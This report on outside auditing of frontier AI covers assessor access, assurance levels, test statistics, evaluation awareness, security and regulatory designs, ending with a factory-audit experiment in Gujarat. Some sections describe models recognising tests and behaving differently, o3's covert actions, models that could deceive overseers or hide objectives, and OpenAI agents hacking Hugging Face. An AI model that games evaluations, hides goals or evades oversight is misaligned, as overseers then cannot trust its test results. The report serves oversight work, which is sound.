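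Access to a model's internals makes the search for failures more efficient. An assessor can calculate which small changes to an input would push the model towards failure, instead of guessing. Researchers developed several of the most effective attacks on closed models this way, working on open models and then finding that the attacks also worked on closed ones. Assessors can also alter the model's activations directly, which may expose failures that are hard to trigger with text.

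A model's internals can sometimes provide evidence that a problem is absent, too. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might flatter its users' political views. If nobody can tell from the model's activations whether a user is conservative or liberal, the model is unlikely to be adjusting its answers to the user's politics. They acknowledge that methods for reading activations are imperfect.

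Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, treat queries as the minimum for an informative audit and ask when an assessor needs more. Queries work on any kind of model and expose less of the developer's property. Cen and Alur also argue that query results accurately show how a system would behave in practice. That advantage shrinks if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test.

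Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) later studied the question experimentally in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* They trained small neural networks to act as auditors, varying the size of each auditor, how many examples it had and how much of a target model it could read. One task was to detect lies by four open-weight language models. The auditor had to pick out the lie from a pair of replies, one false and one honest, so guessing would be right half the time. With 3,000 examples but no activations, accuracy was about 90%. With activations from a single layer of the model, it was 92% with only 100 examples and 98% with 3,000. Adding more layers improved accuracy very little.

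The value of access depended on the task. When a simulated developer secretly swapped in a model's response to a different input, auditors who saw only the final answer did no better than chance, however many queries they made. But for measuring whether a model treated two groups differently, more queries helped more than access to the model's internals. Even the networks with the most access and data fell from 99% to 67% on kinds of lies they had not trained on.

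Goyal and colleagues also describe a 2025 exercise in which researchers gave a model a hidden objective and challenged teams to find it. A team with the weights and training data succeeded, while a team that could only query the model did not.

The right amount of access therefore depends on the claim being checked. An assessor checking that Larkfield's filter blocks requests about pathogens needs the release version, a version with the filter off and the test log, but probably not the weights. Access to the internals matters much more for checking that the model would not deceive its overseers, because a deceptive model could give reassuring answers to every query.

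### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to tell readers how far they can rely on an audit.

| Level | Time | What the auditor sees | What it should catch | What it could miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions, written reasoning, filters on or off; some internal information about one system | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that take skill to bring out; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
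| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some internals; samples of logs; safety documents; staff in several departments | Sloppy practice; cherry-picked test results | Problems outside the samples; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All internals and training data; anything else the auditor asks for | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
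| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | The same, plus tamper-evident records, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026 they thought AAL-1 was already achievable and expected AAL-2 to be achievable by the middle of the year. The top two levels needed new technology, and they guessed that AAL-4 might be ready in late 2027 if serious investment began soon.

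At AAL-1, an auditor mostly accepts Larkfield's written statements and would discover the problem only by breaking the filter. An AAL-2 auditor repeats a sample of the company's tests and checks that the model it is auditing is the one on sale, so it would probably notice that the safety team had tested an old version.

The levels describe confidence in words like "moderate", which no formula converts into a probability, and the cost figures are loose estimates. Still, the levels are useful because they require an auditor to state what it took on trust. The Illinois requirement for "reasonably necessary" materials and the EU Code's "adequate" access leave that unclear.

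Real reviews may not fit a single level of access. After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices studying the agents' behaviour and reasoning. Goyal and colleagues note that the reviewers had to keep to seven agreed questions and could not query the main model involved, and that OpenAI could redact non-public information. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI also asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. According to the summary in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR took no payment and stated that, except where noted, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to the conclusions.

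The reviewers could study what the agents had written, but could not rerun the events with the same model to test an explanation. METR now wants outside investigators to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

### What 10,000 clean tests prove

As an example of an AAL-1 conclusion, Brundage and colleagues describe a three-week evaluation that found "no evidence" that a system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks.

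Suppose a model fails on a fraction *p* of tasks. It passes one test with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent tests with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which a perfect score would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. According to *R-BED* (2026), a proposed framework for evaluating AI systems, it takes exactly 29 clean tests to bring the bound below 10%, 299 to get below 1% and 2,995 to get below 0.1%.

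After 10,000 clean tests, the bound is 3/10,000, or 0.03%. A model that failed at that rate would fail 300,000 times in a billion similar uses. The true rate may be far lower, but the tests cannot show that. Lowering the bound to one failure in a billion would take about three billion clean tests. A rate of 0.03% may be acceptable for minor mistakes, but it is much too high if a single failure could help someone start an epidemic.

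The 0.03% bound is too low unless the tests are independent and resemble real use. Suppose an assessor writes ten requests and has a program reword each one 1,000 times. If all the versions of a request succeed or fail together, the assessor has in effect run only ten tests, and the bound rises to about 26%.

The assumption of similarity fails when someone is attacking the system. The formula applies to requests drawn at random, but an attacker searches for one that works. If one wording in a million gets past Larkfield's filter, random testing will almost certainly miss it. Once somebody finds it and posts it online, anyone who copies it can get through.

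*Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) draws the same distinction between an observed zero and a guaranteed rate, and shows that developers' reported zeros can be hard to interpret. One OpenAI result it examined came from repeated attempts at a single task, while an Anthropic result counted tasks on which the model had 30 attempts each. If a report gives 0% without the number of tests, readers cannot calculate a guaranteed rate from it. The paper covers only reports chosen for their zero or near-zero results, so it does not show how common the practice is.

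### When a model recognises the test

A model may also behave differently because it is being tested. Researchers call the ability to tell tests from real use "evaluation awareness", a term that implies nothing about consciousness.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) asked 12 models to distinguish records of tests from records of real use. Given one of each, the models would rate the test as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time. The newest model from each of the three major closed-source developers did better than its predecessors. This measures whether models can recognise a test when asked, not whether they do so unprompted.

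There is evidence that models recognize when they are being tested. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites measurements that found internal signs of this recognition in Claude on about 26% of problems from a well-known programming benchmark, but in fewer than 1% of real conversations. Most of this recognition can be missing from the model's text. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) notes that Anthropic found unspoken recognition in 6.5% of cases with Claude Mythos Preview, and spoken recognition in only 0.8%.

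A model can behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. When Apollo and OpenAI removed thoughts about being tested from o3's written reasoning, its rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such thoughts in another experiment, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. A test that o3 recognised would therefore have made it look better behaved than it was.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), however, reports that Knecht and colleagues found little change in reasoning models' behavior when they mention being tested. But a model might recognize a test and act on that without mentioning it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites research suggesting that models which learned about evaluations in training may behave more safely without any sign of it in their reasoning,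 and evidence that the size and direction of the effect vary between models. GPT-6 Astra, for example, may have been more reckless in AISI's tests because it suspected a simulation. An assessor therefore cannot correct for recognition by adding a fixed amount to the failure rate.

Running more tests does not solve the problem. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) shows mathematically that if a model follows one strategy whenever it detects a test, a thousand varied tests mostly measure that one strategy. The 10,000 clean results could be accurate and still provide almost no evidence about how the model behaves in real use.

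More realistic tests help somewhat. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) placed models in a simulated AI laboratory as research assistants and examined whether they could tell the scenario from real work. AISI reports that its improved set-up removed most clues from the surroundings. The tasks still revealed the test, because an invitation to sabotage safety research looks unlike ordinary work.

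Chiodo would rather sample a model's behaviour when nothing suggests a test. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads the research group Transluce, objects that sampling real use does not reveal new problems before they happen. His group found that models also adapt to who the user appears to be, and answer somewhat more cautiously when the user seems to work at an AI laboratory. Older models' reasoning sometimes mentioned this, but newer models' reasoning does not.

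Apollo wants outside evaluators to have access to activations, fine-tuning, raw reasoning and versions with fewer safeguards. Anthropic suppressed the internal signs of test recognition in Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview to see how the models then behaved, and Apollo thinks evaluators should be able to do the same whenever a developer can. Apollo would benefit from such a rule, but its argument is sound, since an evaluator who sees only text cannot look for recognition that the text omits. However, the lie-detection results are a reason for caution, because a detector that works on familiar examples may fail on new ones.

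An assessor can also decline to reach a conclusion. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* says Apollo gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* says one reason was that the model recognised it was being tested. Anthropic released the model anyway. The refusal was still more informative than a favourable report based on tests that Apollo did not trust.

### How long does an assessor need?

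Apollo received its first version of Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and a second two days later, and Anthropic released the model on 5 February. Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less, while the EU Code treats 20 business days as appropriate for most tests.

An assessor can usually run existing tests and find obvious weaknesses in one to three weeks, but rarely has time to design new tests, build tools for a particular model or repeat a test that failed for technical reasons. Deep access helps little on such a schedule, because working with activations or fine-tuning takes preparation. A longer test takes more of the developer's staff time and may delay the release. The developer may also keep changing the model, so that the assessor spends a month testing a version nobody will use.

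Charnock and colleagues suggest that an assessor's level of access should depend on the release. Queries and basic information might be enough for a minor update, while a large jump in ability would call for some access to the model's internals. Full access would make sense when the decision to release depends on the assessment's result. This is a reasonable way to ration scarce assessors, although the developer usually decides how large the jump is before any outsider has examined the model.

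### Theft, trade secrets and dangerous information

Deep access is risky. A thief who copied the weights could run the model without safeguards, and nobody could recall the copy. Partial access can also expose trade secrets, since researchers have worked out details of a model's architecture from the probabilities it assigns to words. An assessor's notes on how to get past a filter that blocks dangerous biological information would help an attacker.

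Attackers also target assessors. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole a key to public models from a researcher's poorly protected application and used about $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks. In May, hackers who may have wanted access to frontier models probed METR's systems and tried to trick its staff. Around the same time, METR accidentally exposed a database containing some outputs from sensitive models. It found no evidence that the attackers obtained any confidential data, but it called both incidents near misses.

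Developers can reduce these risks without refusing access. Under on-site review, assessors work in the developer's building and leave the weights and files there. The International Atomic Energy Agency sends more than 300 inspectors to nuclear sites on a similar principle. But a company that controls the room and the computers may be able to see what the assessor is looking for.

Remote access can keep the weights on the developer's servers. The assessor submits a program, such as a fine-tuning job or a search of the activations, and gets back only the results. Casper and colleagues consider this nearly as good as holding the weights, but they acknowledge that designing a flexible and secure interface is still an open problem.

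Secure enclaves, which are protected areas of a computer, could protect both the developer and the assessor. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes a set-up by the organisation OpenMined in which an assessor can keep test questions secret from the developer, so the developer cannot train its model to pass them. OpenMined has tried enclaves with Anthropic and AISI, though by January 2026 only on small systems that were not in commercial use, according to Brundage and colleagues. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) describes isolated networks where a developer's staff can fine-tune a model and study its internals while barriers prevent the weights from leaving. If a developer builds such a network for its own researchers, assessors could work there too.

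Vetting the assessors helps with information that is dangerous to know, because restrictions on a computer can't stop a person from remembering what they saw. Brundage and colleagues think the highest level of audit may require people with security clearances. Requiring clearances would shrink an already small pool of experts, and export controls may keep foreign nationals from seeing some material.

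Casper and colleagues argue that employees may be a greater risk than auditors, since companies routinely hire researchers from competitors. That is true, but auditors still add to the number of people who know the secrets. The stronger argument for access is that nearly everything an assessor needs can stay on the developer's premises or servers. The security objections therefore justify strict control over how assessors work and a ban on copying weights, but they seldom justify denying access.

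As a test of good faith, Apollo proposes that a company give outside evaluators whatever access its own evaluators used, unless it can show that they don't need it. Anthropic has moved in this direction by giving a METR team access similar to an employee's.

### Protection for researchers nobody invited

Independent researchers who test a model through an ordinary account could lose the account or face legal action, because the company's terms of service may forbid the prompts that would reveal a flaw.

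In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues ask companies to make two promises to researchers who act in good faith and follow established rules for disclosing flaws. A legal safe harbour is a promise not to take legal action against them, and a technical safe harbour is a promise not to close their accounts. Longpre and colleagues insist that the company must not be the only judge of good faith, because it could then withdraw the protection from anyone whose findings it disliked. At the time, Meta's and Anthropic's policies allowed the company to be the only judge.

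Companies can reasonably worry that a criminal would claim to be a researcher. Brundage and colleagues would therefore protect only people who follow established best practices, and would still leave victims of careless research a remedy. The EU Code already forbids its signatories to retaliate against legitimate researchers who follow its rules. Elsewhere, researchers depend largely on each company's policy.

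A safe harbour does not give researchers deeper access. An independent researcher could attack Larkfield's filter and publish the result without fear of a lawsuit, but still could not find out which version of the model the safety team had tested.

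## Who decides whether the safeguards are good enough?

An assessor with full access to a developer's records still needs a standard for judging its safeguards. Suppose Larkfield, the invented developer with the outdated filter test, repeats the test on the right model and finds that the filter stops 95% of requests for help with dangerous pathogens. If its safety framework promises at least 90%, the company has complied. But whether 95% is adequate depends on how much harm the remaining requests could do and how much risk the public should bear, and the assessor can't find either answer in the company's records.

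Checking compliance is still worthwhile. Outsiders can read a published framework and argue that it is too weak, but the argument achieves little if the company ignores its own rules. Once an auditor confirms that Larkfield follows its framework, critics can focus on what the framework permits.

### One commitment, checked part by part

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic promises to "maintain or improve on" its ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) protections for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. An auditor could check each part of that promise without settling whether the protections are good enough.

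| What Anthropic promises | Evidence that would show compliance | What remains undecided |
|---|---|---|
| Filters at least as robust as its first "Constitutional Classifiers" | Results of the same attacks on the old and new filters | Whether the first filters were robust enough |
| Access controls for trusted users who are exempt from the filters | The list of exempt users and the checks on each | How strict the checks should be |
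| Continual assessment of attacks, through red-teaming, bug bounties and threat intelligence | Contracts, payments to researchers, and records of flaws and repairs | How long a known flaw may stay open |
| Security controls | Access logs and the results of trial break-ins | Which thieves the controls must stop |

Anthropic has decided for itself which threats its safeguards must cover. In May 2025, it narrowed its ASL-3 security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders. An auditor checking compliance with that standard would have to accept the choice.

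Risk can also grow while safeguards stay equally robust. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 people a year seek a model's help with a weapon and 1% of them get past its filter. If the model raises each of those ten people's chance of success by 1 in 10,000, it adds an average of 0.001 successful attacks a year. If a more capable model with an equally robust filter raises each person's chance by 1 in 1,000, it adds 0.01. Anthropic would have kept its promise, but the risk would be ten times higher.

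The policy's recommendations for the whole industry include a test of adequacy. A developer should make a "strong argument" that its models will not make individuals or small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects to meet this test but does not guarantee that it will. Its chief executive and its responsible scaling officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether the risk assessment is adequate. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the decision if it relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose similar risks anyway.

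About once a year, Anthropic commissions an outside review of whether it followed the policy. The review "will focus on procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Outside reviewers of its Risk Reports comment on the company's reasoning, but Anthropic is required to commission these reviews only if the Trust asks for one, or if a heavily redacted report covers a model that has crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic writes that it would probably be best for third parties to determine which developers' safety arguments are adequate.

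The number of breaches is a poor measure of danger. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of evaluations three days late and that some evaluations had left out basic ways of getting the best performance from a model, such as having it reason step by step. The company judged that both lapses posed minimal risk. But leaving out those methods can make a dangerous model look harmless, whereas a delay need not make a test any less accurate. An auditor who explains that difference is already judging whether the safeguards are good enough. Anthropic then extended the interval between tests from three months to six, partly to avoid rushed work, so the same delay would no longer break the rule.

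Developers can also rewrite more important rules. Anthropic committed in early versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Since February 2026, the company has promised to delay only in certain circumstances, such as when it has a clear lead with a highly capable model. Anthropic argues that if careful developers pause alone, those with the weakest protections will set the pace of development. That may be true, but an auditor cannot report that a developer broke a promise to pause if the developer has already withdrawn it.

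### What a compliance review would involve

Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) explain in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* how an outside body could check whether a company follows its framework. They leave whether the framework itself is good enough to a separate kind of review. When they wrote, 12 companies had published frameworks, and two of them, Anthropic and the Abu Dhabi company G42, had promised compliance reviews.

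Homewood and colleagues compare six kinds of reviewer: the Big Four accounting firms, AI evaluation firms, consultancies, AI audit firms, security auditors and law firms. The Big Four know how to run a compliance review and protect secrets but know little about frontier AI. Evaluation firms such as METR know the models well but had never done a compliance review. The paper therefore suggests that a Big Four firm work with an evaluation firm or other experts. The pairing makes sense, although it can make it unclear who is responsible for what. At Larkfield, the accountants and the evaluators might each assume that the other had checked which model the safety team tested.

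Before a review, someone must turn the company's broad promises into things reviewers can check. Homewood and colleagues give the example of a company that wants its safety case, the argument that a model is safe enough, to remain accurate after release. The company could review the threats every quarter, hold a meeting after each release and name two people to monitor the safety case. A reviewer can check whether the company has met each of these "controls". But a company could meet them all while its safety case was wrong, and whoever writes the controls decides, in effect, how much care is enough. Homewood and colleagues would have the company, or a firm it hires, write them.

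Some promises are too vague for reviewers to check. In its 2025 framework, Anthropic wrote that it "may also" ask outside experts for advice before a final decision, so it would have complied whether it asked or not. Homewood and colleagues warn that reviews of such wording could become box-ticking. They recommend rewriting optional clauses as conditional promises, for example by specifying which test result would require the company to consult an expert. They also recommend that reviewers list the commitments that need clarifying.

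Their proposals range widely in strictness. In the minimal version, a Big Four firm reads high-level documents such as organisation charts and board minutes, and the company announces that a review took place. In the most comprehensive version, a Big Four firm and experts also interview staff and examine technical evidence every 12 months. The company publishes a summary, privately gives detailed results to important outsiders, and delays certain decisions until it complies in the main areas. Only the comprehensive version would be likely to uncover Larkfield's mistake, but a company that chose the minimal one could still advertise an independent review.

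Interviews can reveal problems that employees have not reported to their bosses, and Homewood and colleagues cite evidence of this from other fields. But employees may keep quiet because they fear retaliation or want to protect their pay. The company also has a legal reason to be cautious, since a written finding that it knew of a danger could help someone prove negligence later.

### What an adequacy audit still lacks

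To judge whether safeguards are good enough, auditors would need agreement on how much risk is acceptable, how to measure it and what a competent auditor must do, but there is little agreement on any of these.

Acceptable risk is the hardest to settle because it is partly a question of values. Homewood and colleagues note that Meta and OpenAI define it partly by comparison with what competitors have released. Under such a rule, a company can justify a lower standard by pointing to a competitor's. The assurance levels that Brundage and colleagues propose do not set a threshold for acceptable risk, since an auditor could conclude with high assurance that the safeguards are very poor.

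A numerical standard is easy to write. A 2024 Chinese technical standard requires a generative model to refuse at least 95% of the sampled questions that it should refuse, and no more than 5% of those that it should answer. Any competent tester could check this. Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, call these requirements fairly concrete but note that their effect on the quality and cost of AI systems is unknown. A 5% failure rate might be tolerable for offensive jokes but disastrous for instructions that could start an epidemic.

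Standards bodies made some progress in 2025 and 2026, mostly on management and methods. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025) systematically compares developers' frameworks with international risk-management standards. Its contributors include people from the Standards Council of Canada and MLCommons, which develops AI benchmarks. Such a comparison can show where a framework departs from ordinary practice, but ordinary practice includes no agreed limit on the risk of an engineered epidemic.

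The Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan recommended that NIST start work on standards for specific fields and support an "AI evaluations ecosystem". NIST's draft guide to measuring how much a model helps an attacker could make results from different laboratories comparable, but someone would still have to decide how much help is acceptable.

Companies can already obtain certificates for information security (ISO 27001), as Anthropic has, and for AI management (ISO 42001). Homewood and colleagues report that firms auditing against standards such as ISO 42001 mostly know about applications built on AI models rather than the models themselves.

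Professional rules would also help when auditors disagree. If one firm approves Larkfield's 95% filter and another rejects it, nobody can easily say which was negligent, because the profession has not agreed on what a competent auditor should have tested. A licensing board would have the same difficulty deciding whether to discipline either firm.

### The developer sets the standard

California, Illinois and the White House accord largely let each developer choose its own standard, with or without an auditor to check it. The case for this is that Larkfield's engineers know the model better than any outsider, and a company can respond to a new risk without waiting for a legislature. Anthropic, for example, published five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. The arrangement also costs taxpayers little, although Homewood and colleagues warn that even a modest review has fixed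 costs that may be too high for small companies.

The objection to letting Larkfield decide is that it lacks legitimacy, because an epidemic would mostly harm people who neither own shares in the company nor use its products, and they have no say in its framework. A company that can tighten its rules quickly can also relax them quickly before a profitable release.

Stronger internal oversight can deal with part of this. The EU Code of Practice requires signatories to make someone responsible for assuring the board, or an equivalent body, that their risk management is adequate. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* examines how a company's own auditors could do that work. Internal auditors could tell Larkfield's directors that a 95% filter is too weak, but the directors would still decide how much risk to impose on everyone else.

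### Government sets the outcome and private bodies compete

Hadfield and Clark want to keep the speed of private companies without letting developers set their own goals. They first applied the idea to AI in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020). It works as follows:

1. Government decides what outcome it wants, as a number or a general principle.
2. Private regulators, which can be companies or non-profits, develop ways to achieve that outcome and apply for a licence.
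3. Every developer must hire a licensed regulator but may choose which one, and may switch.
4. Government checks the regulators' results and can suspend or revoke their licences.

The private regulators would have more power than ordinary auditors, since they could set requirements and collect fines. They would compete on price and efficiency, but their licences would require them all to meet the same public goal. Hadfield and Clark argue that this market would attract investors and engineers that a public agency could not, and that governments are poor at developing new technology. A regulator could also get licences in several countries, so a developer could meet several countries' requirements through one regulator. Developers would pay for most of the work, but government would still need its own money and experts. Clark works for Anthropic, which would be a customer in this market.

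California's SB 813 borrows the idea of recognised private assessors but neither sets the outcomes nor makes developers use them.

The model works best when government can observe the outcome. Officials can compare regulators by counting the self-driving car accidents that happen under each. This comparison doesn't work for engineered epidemics, because officials would expect a year without one under either a strict regulator or a careless one.

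Hadfield and Clark address this in an example about biological weapons. Government would license red-teaming companies that could provide "high confidence" that a model would resist the best available attempts to get help with certain toxins. A group of experts would decide what "high confidence" means, assess each company's methods and revise the requirement as they learned more. This is a sensible way to handle uncertainty, but a public body would still be deciding whether the safeguards are adequate, by judging the companies' tests rather than the developer directly.

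Competition among private regulators would also be difficult to create because there are so few developers. Only six companies signed the White House accord. Each regulator might depend on one or two customers, and Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that a field with only two or three developers could hardly sustain a competitive market. Government would also save little by adding a layer of private regulators. Hadfield and Clark suggest that overseeing five or ten regulators would be easier than overseeing 1,000 AI companies, but there are far fewer developers than that to oversee.

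### Would licensed verifiers compete by being lenient?

Larkfield would prefer a regulator that passes its filter, and regulators want Larkfield's business. Hadfield and Clark recognise that the two might "cheat on government goals" together, but reply that government can revoke a lenient regulator's licence. The history of company-paid auditing is a reason to take this danger seriously, but we can still test whether the threat of losing a licence would prevent it.

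A regulator profits from leniency when the extra profit is greater than the chance of getting caught multiplied by the value of the licence it would lose. Suppose a strict verdict would lose a regulator $4 million in profit from Larkfield, and its licence is worth $40 million in future profits. The threat of losing the licence deters leniency only if the chance of getting caught is above 10%. If officials recheck one verdict in 20 and recognise every bad one, the expected loss from leniency is $2 million, so leniency is still profitable. Rechecking one in five, still with every bad verdict recognised, raises the expected loss to $8 million, which is more than the regulator would gain.

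The reply can therefore succeed only if government has testers who can recognise a bad verdict. These testers must often repeat the work, on the same kind of model that private regulators were supposed to understand better than government does. Competitors might help by reporting a lenient rival, as Hadfield and Clark suggest.

The threat to revoke a licence must also be believable. If one regulator serves half the market, revoking its licence could leave several developers unable to release anything until they found another regulator, so officials might settle for a warning. Hadfield and Clark consider limits on market share, which would reduce this problem. They also want developers to be able to switch regulators easily so that regulators have to compete, but this would help developers leave strict regulators as well as expensive ones.

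*Both eyes open* (2023) models such a market mathematically, with one group of private regulators, one group of AI companies and a government that sets the regulators' incentives. It argues that incentives for vigilance help the market improve safety. The paper assumes that government has enough power to make every company that deploys advanced AI use a regulator, which is doubtful in practice. Hadfield and Clark concede that their proposal cannot create the political will to regulate, and they cite the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis and the oversight of Boeing as warnings of what happens without it.

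### A public authority judges, with auditors as its eyes

A government body could instead decide itself whether the safeguards are adequate and use private auditors to gather some of the evidence. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) splits any audit into developing the method, collecting the evidence and judging it, and examines who does each in nine existing auditing regimes, mostly in the United States. In aviation, public bodies take part in all three. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and public bodies only check the auditors.

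Stein and colleagues found that public bodies tend to be more involved when the possible harm to outsiders is great, the risks are uncertain, the information is sensitive and the claims are expensive to verify. From this pattern they derive three steps for policymakers. The first is to decide whether these factors make an audit critical, in which case it needs a public body or experts appointed by one. If it isn't critical, the second step is to consider who has the skills and how many audits there will be. The third is to choose the auditor whose strengths match the audit's needs.

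| Assessment | Who should do it | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Governance, such as whether staff follow procedures | Private auditors under public oversight | Other industries have mature methods |
| Security against theft and intrusion | Mostly private auditors under public oversight | Established methods, though some information is highly sensitive |
| Standard benchmarks that need only queries | Private auditors under public oversight | Cheap, standardised tests and little sensitive information |
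| Attacks using a model's internals, for critical risks | A public body or experts it appoints | Severe risks, secret information and few agreed methods |

The evidence for this division is only suggestive, because Stein and colleagues describe who audits in each industry but do not measure whether the audits work. They assume that an arrangement is likely to be effective if it suits the risks, although politics and history also shaped these regimes. Hadfield and Clark's Boeing example is a reason for caution, since it comes from aviation, one of the industries where public bodies are most involved.

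A public authority has the best claim to legitimacy because voters can remove the government behind it. It also has no client to lose, though a minister's wishes may influence its judgement.

It would also need far more staff than most governments have assigned. Stein and colleagues estimate that direct auditing would take hundreds of people in a jurisdiction like the United States, with up to a dozen collecting evidence on a single threat. They based this on staffing in other industries, scaled to a generative AI industry worth $25 billion, so the estimate is rough and would rise as the industry grew. The EU's unit is far smaller, with 36 people. An understaffed authority would either delay safe models or approve dangerous ones without examining them properly.

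Private auditors can reduce that burden if the authority keeps the final judgement. At Larkfield, a private firm could check the test log and government testers could attack the filter. Officials would then decide whether stopping 95% of requests was enough. But unless the officials had the legal power to delay the release, Larkfield could still act on its own judgement.

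## What happened in other industries when companies chose and paid their auditors?

Companies in many other industries have chosen and paid their own auditors for decades, and those auditors have faced the same temptation to go easy on a paying client. The most direct evidence of how this affects audits, and of whether another arrangement works better, comes from factories in western India.

### Factories in Gujarat

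Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required yearly environmental audits of factories that could pollute heavily. Under the usual system, a factory hires and pays a private audit firm, which measures pollution during three visits a year of about a day each. The firm sends its report to the factory and the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

The written rules for these auditors were stricter than the ones Illinois will apply to AI auditors. The regulator had to recertify each audit team every two years. A team could audit at most 15 factories a year, and a firm could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row. A firm that filed false reports could lose its certification. Even so, regulators, auditors and factories all agreed that the audits were unreliable. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average for an audit, but a full set of readings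 at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were presumably not taking all the readings.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment that changed the auditors' incentives. Working with the regulator, they studied all 473 eligible factories in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat. They left 240 under the usual system and randomly selected the other 233 for a new one:

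1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat measurements. The more accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

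Near the end, the engineers also took repeat readings at a sample of factories under the usual system. For particulates (soot and dust) from boilers, auditors had reported that 93% of these factories were within the legal limit, and had put 73% of them just below it, at 75% to 100% of the limit. The engineers found that 59% of the factories were over the limit. The auditors had apparently made up figures that would pass without attracting attention.

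Across all the pollutants, 29% of audit readings under the usual system falsely showed compliance. The new system cut false reports by about 80%, but auditors still reported suspiciously many particulate readings just below the limit.

Pollution also fell. About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories under the new system. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary.) The reduction was mostly in water pollution and came from the dirtiest factories, while the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed.

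The regulator's penalties probably explain this pattern. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a factory exceeded the limit tenfold, but in fewer than 10% of cases where the excess was below half the limit. Honest audits therefore reduced pollution most where factories expected the regulator to act on them. An honest report on the filter at Larkfield, the invented AI developer, might achieve less if it went only to the company's directors.

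### Which part of the treatment worked?

The experiment cannot show which change mattered most, because every factory in the new system got all the changes at once. Duflo and colleagues had too few factories to test each change separately, and they doubt that some would work alone. If nobody checked the readings, an auditor could pocket a higher fee or share it with the client. Checks alone would be less effective if factories could still choose a lenient auditor.

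The evidence about two of the parts is weaker. When accuracy began to affect pay, the pollution that auditors reported under the new system rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the usual system. This suggests that the bonuses helped, but the researchers did not randomly withhold them from anyone, so another change at the same time could explain the rise.

The other clue is that, in the late checks at factories under the usual system, audit firms had reported more accurately if one of their clients had recently been checked, even though the factories still chose and paid them. Duflo and colleagues call this evidence tentative. It suggests that checking auditors can improve their work even when the companies they audit pay them, as developers would under nearly every current proposal for AI.

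In the study's second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and those same firms reported more truthfully under the new one. The improvement therefore did not come simply from the new system attracting more honest firms, and choosing auditors of good character would have left much of the problem unsolved.

The package cost roughly $1,300 per factory and produced benefits of about $7,300, although Duflo and colleagues consider these figures far from definitive. They also warn that the experiment lasted only two years. If it had run longer, the engineers who repeated the readings might have begun to collude with the auditors.

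### Enron and the limits of a long client list

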